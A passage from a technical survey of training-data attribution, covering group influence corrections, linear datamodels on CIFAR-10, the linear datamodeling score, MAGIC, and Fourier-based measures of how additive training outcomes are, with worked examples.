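Choi and colleagues return to the parameters with a different approach. They multiply the movement that influence predicts for each member of a group by the number of members, and plot the result as a point in parameter space. The mean of these points is the influence estimate for the group. They also prove a stronger result, that the function the group estimate minimises is, apart from constants, the average curvature-weighted squared distance to the points.

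A group's centroid doesn't show how far apart its members are. A group estimate near zero can come from weak effects across all members or from strong effects that cancel. For a single target function, the spread that the centroid omits is half the variance of the members' influence scores.

To test whether this spread helps predict errors, they removed random groups of 1% of the examples from three training sets. For each of 100 test images, they correlated the spread within each group with the squared error of the influence estimate. The median rank correlation was 0.865 for logistic regression on Dogfish, 0.701 for a small network on MNIST and 0.525 for a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10. When they removed half the data, the median correlation fell below 0.15 on all three, so the spread is useful for predicting errors only when the groups are small.

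Cancellation between influences can cause an error in the group estimate. Suppose we remove two clusters of training examples from a regression, and the features of one are orthogonal to those of the other, so the clusters don't interact. The first has an influence sum of 5 and supplies half the curvature in its direction, so its true effect is 10. The second has an influence sum of −5 and supplies a tenth of the curvature in its direction, so its true effect is −5.56. The group estimate is 0 and the true effect is 4.44. No single scaling factor can correct an estimate of zero, but scaling the first cluster's estimate by 2 and the second's by 1.11 gives the exact answer.

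Choi and colleagues find such factors automatically. They divide the group into clusters, keep the direction that influence predicts for each cluster, and use the curvature that remains after the removal to choose how far to move in each direction. This requires solving a small system of equations with one unknown per cluster. For five identical copies in a regression without a penalty, a single cluster gives the exact effect of 10, because all the copies move the model in the same direction.

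The table adds two neural networks to the Dogfish results given earlier, again with the median R² for the predicted change in loss on each test image.

| Method | Dogfish, 30% removed | MNIST, 10% removed | CIFAR-10, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive influence | 0.862 | 0.978 | 0.891 |
| One factor for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Two clusters with separate factors | 0.945 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
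| Same curvature correction in all directions | 0.990 | 0.999 | not reported |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from the single factor, as expected for random groups. On Dogfish, the second cluster helped more than the single factor. Adding more clusters helped further, and using ten clusters raised the Dogfish figure to 0.983.

The clusters can be very unequal in size. In one MNIST group of 6,000 images, the smaller cluster had three members. Even so, leaving out the contribution of each group's smaller cluster lowered the median R² across all the MNIST groups from 0.995 to 0.636.

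The method corrects only the estimated change in the parameters. It still treats the target function as linear in them, so it would predict no change in the squared error of a prediction that starts out exactly right.

As in the Dogfish test described earlier, the reference values came from a local response function, which penalises changes to the trained model, rather than from retraining. Previous work had found that influence estimates for neural networks match this function better than they match retraining. The penalties keep the new model near the old one, where approximations based on local curvature are most likely to be accurate.

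The choice of reference may have made a large difference. Against the local response function, additive influence ranked the CIFAR-10 groups with a median correlation of 0.986. In the retraining tests of Heo and colleagues, its correlation was close to zero on the harder tasks, but those tests also differed in using groups of similar examples and the average test loss. The high R² values show that separate factors improve the prediction of a local response, but not how much they would improve the prediction of what happens after retraining.

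## The test of linear datamodels on CIFAR-10

Linear datamodels are fitted to the results of real retraining, so they avoid the approximations behind influence estimates. In 2022 Ilyas and colleagues tested them with hundreds of thousands of image classifiers. A linear datamodel makes its prediction by adding up a fixed weight for each training example in the subset, so measuring its accuracy on new subsets also tests whether the effects of examples add up.

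### 300,000 networks and one regression per test image

Ilyas and colleagues drew 300,000 random halves of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-9 on each. Each network took 17 seconds to train and reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 93% for networks trained on all the images. They could run every network on every test image, so the same 300,000 networks were enough to fit 10,000 datamodels, one for each test image.

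The target function was the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. Recording only whether the classification was right or wrong would have worked less well, because more than 30% of the test images were always classified correctly or always misclassified, leaving no variation for a regression to explain.

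Each datamodel had 50,000 weights, one per training image. The regression penalised the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Without this penalty, datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new outcomes less accurately than penalised ones fitted to 10,000.

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99. They wrote that they had "very little justification" for expecting a linear function to do so well. Saunshi and colleagues later analysed the linear fit mathematically (see the next section).

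### The noise floor

Even a perfect datamodel can't predict the seed noise in a single training run. With v(S) as the average outcome and σ² as the variance of that noise, the average squared error of a prediction is

E[(prediction − v(S))²] + σ².

Ilyas and colleagues estimated the second term, the noise floor, and compared it with the datamodels' error as the number of networks grew. The error is hard to interpret without the noise floor, because even a perfect datamodel can't predict the noise. At the noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, noise makes up 77% of the variance between single runs on different halves of the training set, so a perfect datamodel would appear to explain less than a quarter of that variance.

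The distance from the floor has two sources:

E[(prediction − v(S))²] = E[(prediction − best linear)²] + E[(best linear − v(S))²].

The best linear function is the one that an unlimited number of training runs would give. The gap between the fitted datamodel and this function is estimation error, and the gap between this function and the truth comes from interactions. The datamodel's distance from the floor is the sum of these two gaps. Neither can be negative, so the distance is an upper bound on each. If it is small, interactions are small on average, but a large distance could come from either interactions or too few training runs.

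The bound applies only to random halves of the training set, the kind of subset used in the test. About one in 1,000 of these halves omits every image in a given cluster of ten redundant images, so even a large effect from losing the whole cluster adds little to the average error.

The correlation of 0.99 also pools different test images, which can inflate it. Some images are easy and have large margins whichever half of the training set the network sees. If differences between images made up 98% of the variance, a datamodel that always predicted each image's average margin would have a correlation of 0.99. The ratio of 3.43 suggests that pooling did raise the correlation. At that ratio, averaging 100 runs still leaves enough noise to limit the correlation for a single image to about 0.98, even for perfect predictions. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three test images separately, and the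 relationship was still clearly linear for each.

### Removing chosen sets of images

Random halves of the training set are the easiest test for a datamodel fitted to such halves. Removing a few carefully chosen images from the full training set is a harder test, because the datamodel has to extrapolate to training sets nearly twice as large as any it was fitted to, and because the removed images are likely to be related.

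Ilyas and colleagues chose the sets separately for each test image, in five ways:

- the training images most similar to it in a trained network's internal features
- those with the highest influence estimates
- those with the highest scores from TracIn, which compares gradients recorded during training
- those with the most positive datamodel weights
- those with the most negative datamodel weights

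The removed sets ranged from 10 to 1,280 images, or 0.02% to 2.6% of the training data. For each set, 10 or 20 networks were trained without those images, and their average margin was compared with that of 10,000 networks trained on all the data.

The Pearson correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.96. The correlation was 0.90 in the same test on Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a collection of satellite photos showing 62 kinds of land use, with 21,404 training images. The datamodels for FMoW were fitted to random subsets with 75% of the data.

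They then looked for removals that would make the predictions fail. Removing up to 10,240 images, about 20% of the data, made the predictions less precise, but the correlation remained high. Removing up to 2,560 images with zero weight had almost no effect, as predicted. That result rules out many small effects adding up to a large one, but it is weak evidence against redundancy. The images were chosen at random from those with zero weight, so a redundant cluster could have gone unnoticed unless all of it happened to be removed.

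### How a high correlation can hide bad predictions

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.90 are calculated across many test images, several ways of choosing sets, and very different set sizes. Removing a large set of the examples with the most positive weights has a large effect, and removing a small set often has an effect near zero. A method can get a high correlation just by telling these two cases apart.

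Suppose the true effects average 0 in half the sets and 10 in the other half, and the predictions have the same averages. Within each half, the true effects and the predictions both have a standard deviation of 1 but are unrelated to each other. The predictions are then useless for comparing two sets from the same half. But the difference between the halves contributes 25 to the variance and the variation within them only 1, so the overall correlation is 25/26, or about 0.96.

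The CIFAR-10 predictions were better than that. The correlations were even higher among sets chosen by the same method, and plots for five individual test images were nearly straight lines. But both the correlations and the plots combine sets of different sizes, and a few badly mispredicted clusters among thousands of sets would hardly change either.

### Finding small sets that flip a prediction

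Ilyas and colleagues also used the datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify a given test image. They count an image as misclassified when its average margin is below zero. For each of 300 test images, the search worked as follows:

1. Remove the 10 training images with the largest weights, train 20 networks on the rest and average their margins.
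2. Repeat with the top 20, 40, 80 and so on, up to 1,280.
3. Interpolate between the results to estimate how many removals bring the average margin to zero.
4. Add 20% to that number, remove that many images and retrain as a check.

The extra 20% was needed because the interpolated number puts the margin right at the threshold. After retraining, 67% of the test images were misclassified without the extra 20%, compared with 92% with it.

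For about half of the test images, the search found a set of 250 or fewer training images (0.5% of the data) whose removal flipped the prediction. (The paper's introduction puts the number below 200.) For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 was enough. When the best of the other scoring methods guided the same search, flipping the predictions for a fifth of the test images took more than 600 removals per image. Changing labels was more effective than removing images. For half of the test images, giving 35 chosen training images the same wrong label flipped the prediction.

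Retraining can confirm that removing a set of images flips the prediction, but not that the set is the smallest that would. The datamodel ranks images one by one, so the search can miss a smaller set whose images interact. For example, suppose a test image has a margin of 5.5. Six unrelated training images each raise it by 1. Any one of five interchangeable images raises it by 8, and the other four then add nothing. An interchangeable image makes a difference only in the 1/16 of random halves of the training set that lack the other four, so its weight is 8/16, or 0.5. The search removes the six images with weight 1, although removing the five interchangeable ones would also flip the prediction.

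### The effect of the sampling fraction

Fitting the datamodels to smaller or larger subsets changes their weights. As well as training networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million on random 10% subsets, 750,000 on 20% subsets and 600,000 on 75% subsets. Datamodels fitted at each subset size still predicted the effects of removing chosen sets of examples, but each was better for some kinds of set and worse for others.

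They suggest that training on small subsets of the data reveals the effects of large groups, while training on large subsets reveals the effects of small groups. For a photo of a plane against a blue sky, if nearly every subset contains plenty of similar photos, the margin barely changes and the regression gives no single photo much weight, even if the similar photos matter a great deal together. Smaller subsets sometimes lack the whole group, and the regression then divides the group's effect among its members. But if a prediction depends on just two or three unusual photos, small subsets usually lack them, and so much else is missing that their effect is hard to detect.

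For interchangeable images, the predicted effect of removing the group depends strongly on the sampling fraction α. If the group has c images, each gets a weight of (1 − α)^(c−1) times the group's full effect. The table gives the predicted effect of removing all c images as a percentage of the true effect.

| Interchangeable images | α = 10% | α = 20% | α = 50% | α = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180% | 160% | 100% | 50% |
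| 5 | 328% | 205% | 31% | 2% |
| 10 | 387% | 134% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 270% | 29% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

No single fraction is right for every group. Datamodels fitted with a high fraction almost entirely miss the effect of removing larger groups. Those fitted with a low fraction detect it but overstate the effect of removing small groups, because a small subset often contains no substitute for a given image.

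Ilyas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated regression with 125 data points and 150 features, each present in 10% to 50% of the points. They removed all the points with a given feature and compared the true effect with the datamodels' predictions. Datamodels fitted at high fractions gave the best predictions for rare features, and those fitted at low fractions gave the best predictions for common ones.

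Another drawback of low fractions is that they produce weaker networks. Networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 were only 72% accurate, so the images that matter most to them may differ from those that matter most to a network trained on the full training set.

### The linear datamodeling score

The test on random subsets became the usual way to compare attribution methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned it into a metric called the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. For one test example, the calculation is:

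1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the target function, usually averaged over several runs.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the recorded outcomes.

The final score is the average over many test examples. Adding the scores of the included examples ranks the subsets in the same order as subtracting the scores of the removed ones, so the test applies to removal too. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to estimate this average. They describe fitted datamodels as a kind of "oracle" for the metric, since datamodels are fitted directly to predict outcomes on random subsets.

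The score is still widely used. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, includes it as a built-in test. The library's guide also states additivity as a working assumption.

A low score can be due to noise rather than bad attributions. Vary and colleagues show that with R runs per subset and a noise-to-signal ratio λ, noise divides the Pearson version of the score by √(1 + λ/R). With the usual five runs, a perfect method would score about 0.98 on their BERT task but 0.77 on CIFAR-10. They correct for this by estimating the noise from differences between runs on the same subset, which requires at least two runs per subset.

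### Does the score reward methods for assuming additivity?

Hu and colleagues object that the score relies on an additive assumption, which they had shown to be false even in linear regression. They ask whether a high score means a method is better or only that it is "more aligned with the potentially flawed additive assumption". They call for metrics that capture interactions.

Only the predictions in this test are additive. The outcomes come from real retraining, so they include every interaction that affects the sampled subsets. If interactions changed the order of those outcomes, a method that ignored them would score lower. A high score is therefore evidence that a sum ranks such subsets well, and a method gets no credit just for assuming additivity.

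The reply doesn't cover methods that model interactions. Step 3 reduces every method to one number per example, so even if a method predicts interactions correctly, those predictions don't count toward its score. Heidari and colleagues give an example with four data sources, in which a model succeeds only if it has source 1 or 2 and also source 3 or 4. They score each source by its Shapley value, the average effect of adding it over all orders of the sources. By symmetry, each source scores 1/4, so every pair sums to 1/2, but four of the six pairs lead to success and two don't. Because the sums are all equal, the LDS is undefined, even though every Shapley value is correct.

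The same loss of information occurred on a task with eight data sources, where answers require several sources together. A nonlinear datamodel's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the retraining outcomes. Replacing those predictions with sums of the datamodel's Shapley values lowered the correlation to 0.39, barely higher than the 0.34 of a linear datamodel.

This problem is easy to avoid by skipping step 3 and correlating the outcomes with the method's prediction for each subset. A rank correlation would still not reflect the size of the effects, so Heidari and colleagues also measure the prediction error.

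A harder problem is that random subsets rarely test the most influential groups. Among 500 random halves, there is a better than even chance that every half contains at least one member of a given redundant cluster of ten. Hu and colleagues' concern is therefore justified when the score is used to choose a method for finding such groups.

### Exact first-order estimates with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made it easier to separate interactions from errors in influence estimates by computing the first-order estimate exactly.

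The method gives each training example a weight in the loss, normally 1, and treats the trained model's loss on a test example as a function of these weights. It works backwards through the training run, adding up how much a small change in each example's weight would have altered the test loss through its effect on each step. This gives the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each weight. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

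They also fix the initial parameters and the data order for both the original run and the retraining. This removes seed noise, so the method predicts what would have happened to this particular model rather than to an average one.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random sets of training examples and retraining. With 1% of the data removed, the average LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while the best existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the average LDS was 0.97, and the existing methods did no better than chance. The predicted effects were also nearly the right size, which LDS does not measure because it is a rank correlation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, because they were designed to predict the average over seeds.

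These results show that in neural networks, the effects of removing training examples can be very close to additive when the removed set is small and random. For such sets, the earlier failures of influence estimates came mostly from approximations and noise, not from interactions between examples.

The score fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, which they attribute to curvature. The linear prediction uses the derivative of the test loss at the full training set, so it becomes less accurate further away. Some of the curvature comes from single examples, but the share due to interactions should grow quickly as more data is removed, because it depends on which examples are removed together. When 1% of the data is removed at random, both examples in a given pair are removed once in 10,000 trials, compared with once in 25 when 20% is removed. A high score at 1% is therefore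 very weak evidence about redundant pairs, and even weaker evidence about larger clusters.

A linear datamodel averages over subsets far from the full training set, so it can detect some redundancy that the derivative misses, but it may mispredict the effect of removing a single example.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights on the data causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and no additive method can predict well for them. Engineers can often modify a procedure to make it smooth. One simple way is to analyse only the part of the run after the first few hundred steps, but this leaves out the effects of the data in those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that the validity of the attributions depends on the training recipe.

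The other limitation is computation, since each test example requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by running them on weighted combinations of test examples and estimating the individual results from those. Its predictions for a removed set are still sums over the set's members, so it makes attribution faster without capturing interactions.

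## Measuring with Fourier analysis how much of the training outcome is linear

The gap between a fitted datamodel's error and the noise floor has two possible causes: interactions between examples and too few training runs. Saunshi and colleagues (ICLR 2023) separate the two with harmonic analysis, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. They split a training outcome by the number of examples that act together, which takes the place of frequency. This gives the exact error of the best possible linear datamodel, and leads to a way to estimate that error without fitting a datamodel.

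### Splitting the outcome into uncorrelated parts

Suppose each training example enters the training subset independently with probability p. The CIFAR-10 experiments instead used subsets of a fixed size, but the difference is small for large datasets. With 50,000 images and p = 0.5, the subset size has a mean of 25,000 and a standard deviation of about 112.

The exact expansion in the first section writes the outcome as a sum of products of the zᵢ, which are 1 for included examples and 0 for the rest. These products are correlated with each other. For instance, z₁z₂ can be 1 only when z₁ is 1, so a linear fit absorbs part of the pair term into the weights of the single examples. To remove the overlap, replace each zᵢ by

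uᵢ = (zᵢ − p)/s, where s = √(p(1 − p)).

This number has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At p = 0.5 it is +1 for an included example and −1 for an excluded one. At p = 0.9 it is +1/3 and −3, because exclusions are rarer and each one has to count for more. The outcome then becomes

v = a₀ + Σ aᵢuᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖuᵢuⱼuₖ + …

No two of these products are correlated. If an example appears in one product but not in the other, its u averages to zero whatever the other examples do, so the average of the two multiplied together is zero as well. The variances of the terms therefore add up:

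Var(v) = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …,

where W₁ is the sum of the squared coefficients of single examples, W₂ is the same sum for pairs, and so on. Unlike the coefficients of the earlier expansion, these coefficients depend on p.

### The error that no linear datamodel can avoid

A linear datamodel can produce only the constant and the single-example terms. Since those are uncorrelated with everything else, nothing it does can reduce the rest. The best linear datamodel matches a₀ and every aᵢ exactly, and its average squared error is

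R = W₂ + W₃ + W₄ + …

Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, credit this identity to Saunshi and colleagues and use it as the benchmark for a proposed set of attribution scores. The fraction W₁/Var(v) is the linear share of the variance, the most that any linear datamodel can explain.

The weight of example i in the best linear datamodel is wᵢ = aᵢ/s. Working out the average that defines aᵢ shows that wᵢ also equals the average outcome over subsets that contain i minus the average over subsets that don't. Feldman and Zhang used this difference in 2020 to estimate the influence of single examples without fitting a regression. With unlimited training runs, their method and the regression therefore give the same scores.

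In practice, datamodels and influence estimates can differ. Ilyas and colleagues, who proved a version of the equivalence for random halves, found that datamodels predicted outcomes better on every measure they tried. They looked for the reason in the number of networks trained, the use of margins instead of right-or-wrong outcomes, and the penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty is easy to analyse here because the terms are uncorrelated, so we can treat each weight separately. A penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights moves every weight towards zero by λ/(2p(1 − p)), and any weight that reaches zero stays there. This could only increase the error if runs were unlimited, but with a limited number it removes thousands of small weights that are mostly noise.

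### Two examples at different inclusion probabilities

Take the two toy cases from the first section. In one, the model answers correctly only if it has both of two examples, so v = z₁z₂. Substituting zᵢ = p + suᵢ gives

v = p² + ps·u₁ + ps·u₂ + s²·u₁u₂.

The single-example terms have variance W₁ = 2p²s² = 2p³(1 − p), and the pair term has variance W₂ = s⁴ = p²(1 − p)². Dividing W₁ by their sum gives a linear share of

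2p/(1 + p).

That is 1/1.5, or 67%, at p = 0.5, and 1.8/1.9, or 95%, at p = 0.9.

In the other case, either example is enough, so the model fails only if both are absent. This is the first case with absence in place of presence, so the same formula applies with 1 − p in place of p. The linear share is

2(1 − p)/(2 − p),

which is again 67% at p = 0.5 but only 0.2/1.1, or 18%, at p = 0.9.

| Inclusion probability p | Linear share, needs both | Linear share, needs either | R in both cases |
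|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 95% | 0.0081 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 18% | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 2% | 0.0001 |

At p = 0.9, exactly one of the two examples is missing in 18% of subsets, and both are missing in 1%. A model that needs both examples therefore usually fails because one is missing, and a linear function can fit these failures while getting the rare case where both are missing wrong. A model that needs at least one of them fails only in the 1% of subsets missing both, and the subsets missing one show no effect.

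The error R can shrink even as the linear share falls. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the linear datamodel for the redundant pair explains 18% of the variance instead of 67%, yet its average squared error falls to about an eighth of what it was. This happens because the outcome is now correct 99% of the time and so varies little. Reports of a small error should therefore also give the variance.

At p = 0.5 the two cases are even harder to tell apart. Both have weights of 1/2 and the same R, and their datamodels differ only in the constant. But removing one example from the full set makes one model fail and does not harm the other. Heidari and colleagues make the same point with a four-source example whose Shapley values are identical to those of a purely additive function.

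### The average effect of deleting a group

Saunshi and colleagues also prove that the average effect of deleting a group A equals the sum of its members' individual influences plus a residual. The average is taken over random subsets of the training set, deleting from each subset any members of A it contains. The group effect G(A), by contrast, is the effect of deleting A from the full training set.

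The result takes one step to derive. Deleting A fixes uᵢ at −r for each member, where r = √(p/(1 − p)), while the u of every other example still averages to zero. Any term that involves an example outside A therefore vanishes from the average, which leaves

average effect of deleting A = −p Σ wᵢ + Σ (−r)^|B| a_B.

The first sum runs over the members of A. Each −pwᵢ is the average effect of deleting i alone, because i was in the subset with probability p. The second sum is the residual, and it runs over the subsets B of A that contain two or more examples.

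The exact formula for D(A) also includes interactions with data that stay in the training set. These interactions drop out here because those data vary at random. A group can therefore look additive on average and still have a non-additive effect when all the other data are present.

The factor r^|B| explains why p matters so much for groups. At p = 0.5, r is 1 and each coefficient enters the residual at its own size. At p = 0.9, r is 3, so the residual multiplies a pair coefficient by 9 and a triple coefficient by 27. The pair coefficient in the toy cases is only 0.09 in magnitude at that probability, but it contributes 0.81 to the average effect:

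| At p = 0.9 | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of average individual effects | −1.62 | −0.18 |
| Residual | +0.81 | −0.81 |
| Average effect of deleting both | −0.81 | −0.99 |

The complementary pair has a linear share of 95%, yet the sum of the two individual effects is twice the true average effect of removing both. The datamodel makes a similar error on the full training set. Its weights are 0.9 each, so it predicts that removing both examples will change the outcome by −1.8, but the outcome can only fall from 1 to 0.

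### How far a small average error can mislead

The theorem also yields a limit on how large the residual can be, given R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the residual for a group of k examples is at most

√R × √((1 − p)^(−k) − 1 − kp/(1 − p)).

The limit becomes useless as (1 − p)^k, the probability that a random subset misses the whole group, becomes small. Suppose p = 0.5 and R = 0.001, on an outcome that runs from 0 to 1. For a group of two examples, the residual can't exceed 0.03. For a group of ten it can reach 1, the full range of the outcome, and for twenty the limit is 32, which rules out nothing.

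Ten interchangeable examples, any one of which is enough to produce the outcome, reach the limit. Only one in 1,024 random halves of the training set lacks all ten, so the outcome's variance is 0.00098 and the linear datamodel's error is slightly lower. The average individual effects add up to −0.01, but deleting all ten examples changes the outcome by −1.

The majority example from the first section is more extreme. There, the model is right whenever its training set contains more than half of 101 related examples. At p = 0.5, the linear share is 64%, and a datamodel gives each of these examples a clear positive weight. At p = 0.9, a random subset contains about 91 of the 101, and the chance that it contains 50 or fewer is below 10⁻²², so in practice every model trained on such subsets gives the right answer. The fitted datamodel then has no measurable error, but all its weights are zero.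 It predicts that removing any 51 of these examples will have no effect, when in fact removing them makes the answer wrong.

A linearity result therefore holds for the distribution of subsets on which it was measured. The near-perfect fit on random halves of CIFAR-10 doesn't establish that the fit would be as good on other kinds of subsets. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this when they went on to remove chosen images, writing that such a use is "not a priori guaranteed to work". Their later tests on chosen removals are separate evidence.

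The same dependence on p may help explain why the linear predictions of Ilyas and Engstrom got worse as they removed more data. Suppose that, near the full training set, the outcome has only single effects and pair terms, and that the average single effects stay about the same. Then W₂/W₁ is proportional to p(1 − p), so pair interactions are about 16 times as important, relative to single effects, when 20% of the data is removed as when 1% is removed.

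### Estimating the error from pairs of overlapping subsets

Computing R from its definition would require every coefficient for pairs, triples and larger sets. Saunshi and colleagues avoid this by using noise stability, which measures how similar a function's values stay when some of its inputs change at random.

Draw a random subset S. To make a second subset S′, go through the examples one at a time. With probability ρ, give the example the same status as in S, and otherwise decide again at random whether to include it. The two values of uᵢ then have correlation ρ. For a product of two u's the correlation is ρ², for three it is ρ³, and different products remain uncorrelated. If h(ρ) is the average of v(S) × v(S′) over many such pairs, then

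h(ρ) = a₀² + ρW₁ + ρ²W₂ + ρ³W₃ + …

The interactions shrink faster than the linear part as the subsets become less alike. At ρ = 0, h equals a₀² and its slope is W₁. At ρ = 1, the subsets are identical, and h(1) is the sum of all the terms. So R = h(1) − a₀² − W₁.

As Karchmer and colleagues describe the algorithm, it estimates h at 0, ρ and 2ρ for some small ρ, fits a quadratic curve through the three values to get the height and slope, and subtracts both from h(1). For the model that needs both examples, with p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the calculation is:

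1. The three values are h(0) = 0.0625, h(0.2) = 0.09 and h(0.4) = 0.1225.
2. The slope at zero is (4 × 0.09 − 3 × 0.0625 − 0.1225)/0.4 = 0.125.
3. The outcome is correct in a quarter of subsets, so h(1) = 0.25.
4. The error of the best linear fit is 0.25 − 0.0625 − 0.125 = 0.0625.

This matches the table and doesn't require finding a weight for either example. It is exact because the outcome has no terms beyond pairs. If the outcome also had terms for triples, the estimate of R would be too high by 2ρ²W₃, or 8% of W₃ at ρ = 0.2, plus smaller amounts for larger sets.

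### How many training runs the estimate takes

A smaller ρ reduces that bias but makes the slope noisier. Averaging over m pairs leaves an error of about 1/√m in each value of h, and dividing by ρ to get the slope magnifies it. To bring both down to ε, ρ has to be about √ε and m about 1/ε³, the rate in the theorem. A straight line through two points would have a bias proportional to ρ instead of ρ², and would need about 1/ε⁴ pairs.

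This rate doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Fitting a datamodel means estimating a separate weight for every example, so it takes more work as the dataset grows, whereas the work needed to estimate R depends only on the precision required.

But high precision still takes too many training runs for most purposes. Ignoring constants, the rate implies about 1,000 runs for ε = 0.1 and a million for ε = 0.01, which is more than three times the number of networks behind the main CIFAR-10 datamodels. If we scale the target function to have mean 0 and variance 1, and train on 8,000 pairs of subsets with ρ = 0.2 and 2,000 pairs with ρ = 0.4, those 20,000 runs estimate the linear share for a single test example with a standard error of about 0.13. The same networks can be used for every test example, so an average over a whole test set can be more precise. The method is therefore better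 suited to testing whether a kind of training is roughly linear than to comparing two test images.

Seed noise can also be mistaken for interaction. When the two subsets differ, training on them with independent seeds avoids this, because the noise in the two runs is unrelated and averages out of the product. At ρ = 1 the two subsets are identical, so training once per subset and squaring the result adds the whole noise variance to h(1) and therefore to R. Saunshi and colleagues suggest averaging over 10 to 50 runs per subset, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

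The size of the remaining bias depends on the task. At the noise-to-signal ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, squaring an average of 10 runs would make a perfectly linear outcome look 26% nonlinear, and averaging 50 runs would make it look 6% nonlinear. At the ratio of 0.19 from their BERT task, the figure for 10 runs would be about 2%. Multiplying the results of two independent runs on the same subset, instead of squaring their average, removes the bias.

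### Checking attribution scores without recomputing them

The estimate of R is useful when one party has to trust attribution scores that another party computes. Karchmer and colleagues consider a company that pays people for their training data in proportion to these scores. A contributor could train a few models on random subsets and measure how well the scores predict the outcomes. This takes about 1/ε² training runs, but the result is hard to interpret, because an average squared error of 0.22 might be the best any linear function could achieve, or honestly computed scores might have had an error of 0.022.

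The company could, for instance, halve every score and save half the money. If it also adjusts the constant, the decomposition shows that the squared error rises by exactly W₁/4, because each linear coefficient is off by half its size. Detecting that rise requires knowing R as well as the total error.

Running the residual estimate would cost the contributor about 1/ε³ training runs. Karchmer and colleagues shift most of this work to the company in a protocol with two messages:

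1. The contributor sends a list of about 1/ε³ random subsets and seeds, having secretly marked about 1/ε² of them.
2. The company trains a model on each subset and returns all the models along with its scores.
3. The contributor retrains the marked ones and stops if any model differs from the one it received.
4. If they all match, the contributor uses the company's models to estimate both R and the error of the scores, and accepts the scores if the two are close.

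A company that falsifies many models will probably fail the check in step 3. If it falsifies only a few, the false models can't change the estimate of R by much, which Karchmer and colleagues prove for a company with unlimited computing power. The contributor's own work falls to about 1/ε² runs, regardless of the dataset's size.

The guarantee covers average error, so the company could slightly raise some contributors' scores and still pass. Raising the scores of ten contributors by β each adds 10p(1 − p)β² to the squared error. At p = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, the company could raise each of the ten scores by up to about 0.06.

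The protocol also fixes the random seed of each run, so the outcome is a deterministic function of the subset. If the company and the contributor use one seed throughout, and small changes to the data change the outcome unpredictably, those erratic changes are part of v. They appear in R as interactions, mostly among large sets of examples. A large R under a fixed seed may therefore come from unstable training, even if no identifiable group of examples is redundant or complementary.

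Even with the seed noise averaged out, R measures only the total strength of the interactions for each test example. Identifying which training examples interact requires a model that includes some of the higher-degree terms.

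## Kernel, sparse and learned models of group effects

A training set of 50,000 examples contains 1,249,975,000 pairs and about 21 trillion triples. A surrogate model for CIFAR-10 with one coefficient per pair would have more than 4,000 unknowns for each of the 300,000 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on random halves of the data. The decomposition by degree in the previous section avoids this problem because it measures only the total strength of the interactions. Predicting the effect of a particular group requires an assumption about how the interactions are structured.

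Four recent methods rely on different assumptions: that few interactions are large, that similar subsets have similar outcomes, that examples interact when they move the parameters in similar directions, and that a text encoder can learn group effects from many training runs. Low-rank tensor surrogates, covered in the next section, rely on a fifth assumption.

### Sparse interactions among CIFAR-10 images

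If only a few interaction terms matter, the number of training runs needed to find them grows in proportion to how many matter, but only with the logarithm of how many are possible. *ProxySPEX* also assumes hierarchy, meaning that when several units have a large joint term, smaller sets of those units also have large terms.

The algorithm fits gradient-boosted trees to the training outcomes. Each tree sorts the subsets by yes-or-no tests, such as whether a subset contains image 17, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A branch that tests for three images can represent an interaction among them, so tree depth limits the interaction degree. Cross-validation selects a maximum depth of 3, a maximum depth of 5, or no limit.

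The next step is to convert each tree into the uncorrelated terms of the previous section. Take the model that needs both of two examples, with each example included half the time, so that u is +1 for an included example and −1 for an excluded one. A tree can represent this model by splitting on whether example 1 is present and, if it is, on whether example 2 is present.

1. With example 1 present, the prediction is 1 or 0 depending on example 2, which is ½ + ½u₂.
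2. With example 1 absent, the prediction is 0.
3. The average of the two branches gives the terms without u₁, and half their difference gives the terms with it. The result is ¼ + ¼u₁ + ¼u₂ + ¼u₁u₂.

The algorithm adds up these terms over all the trees and keeps only the largest.

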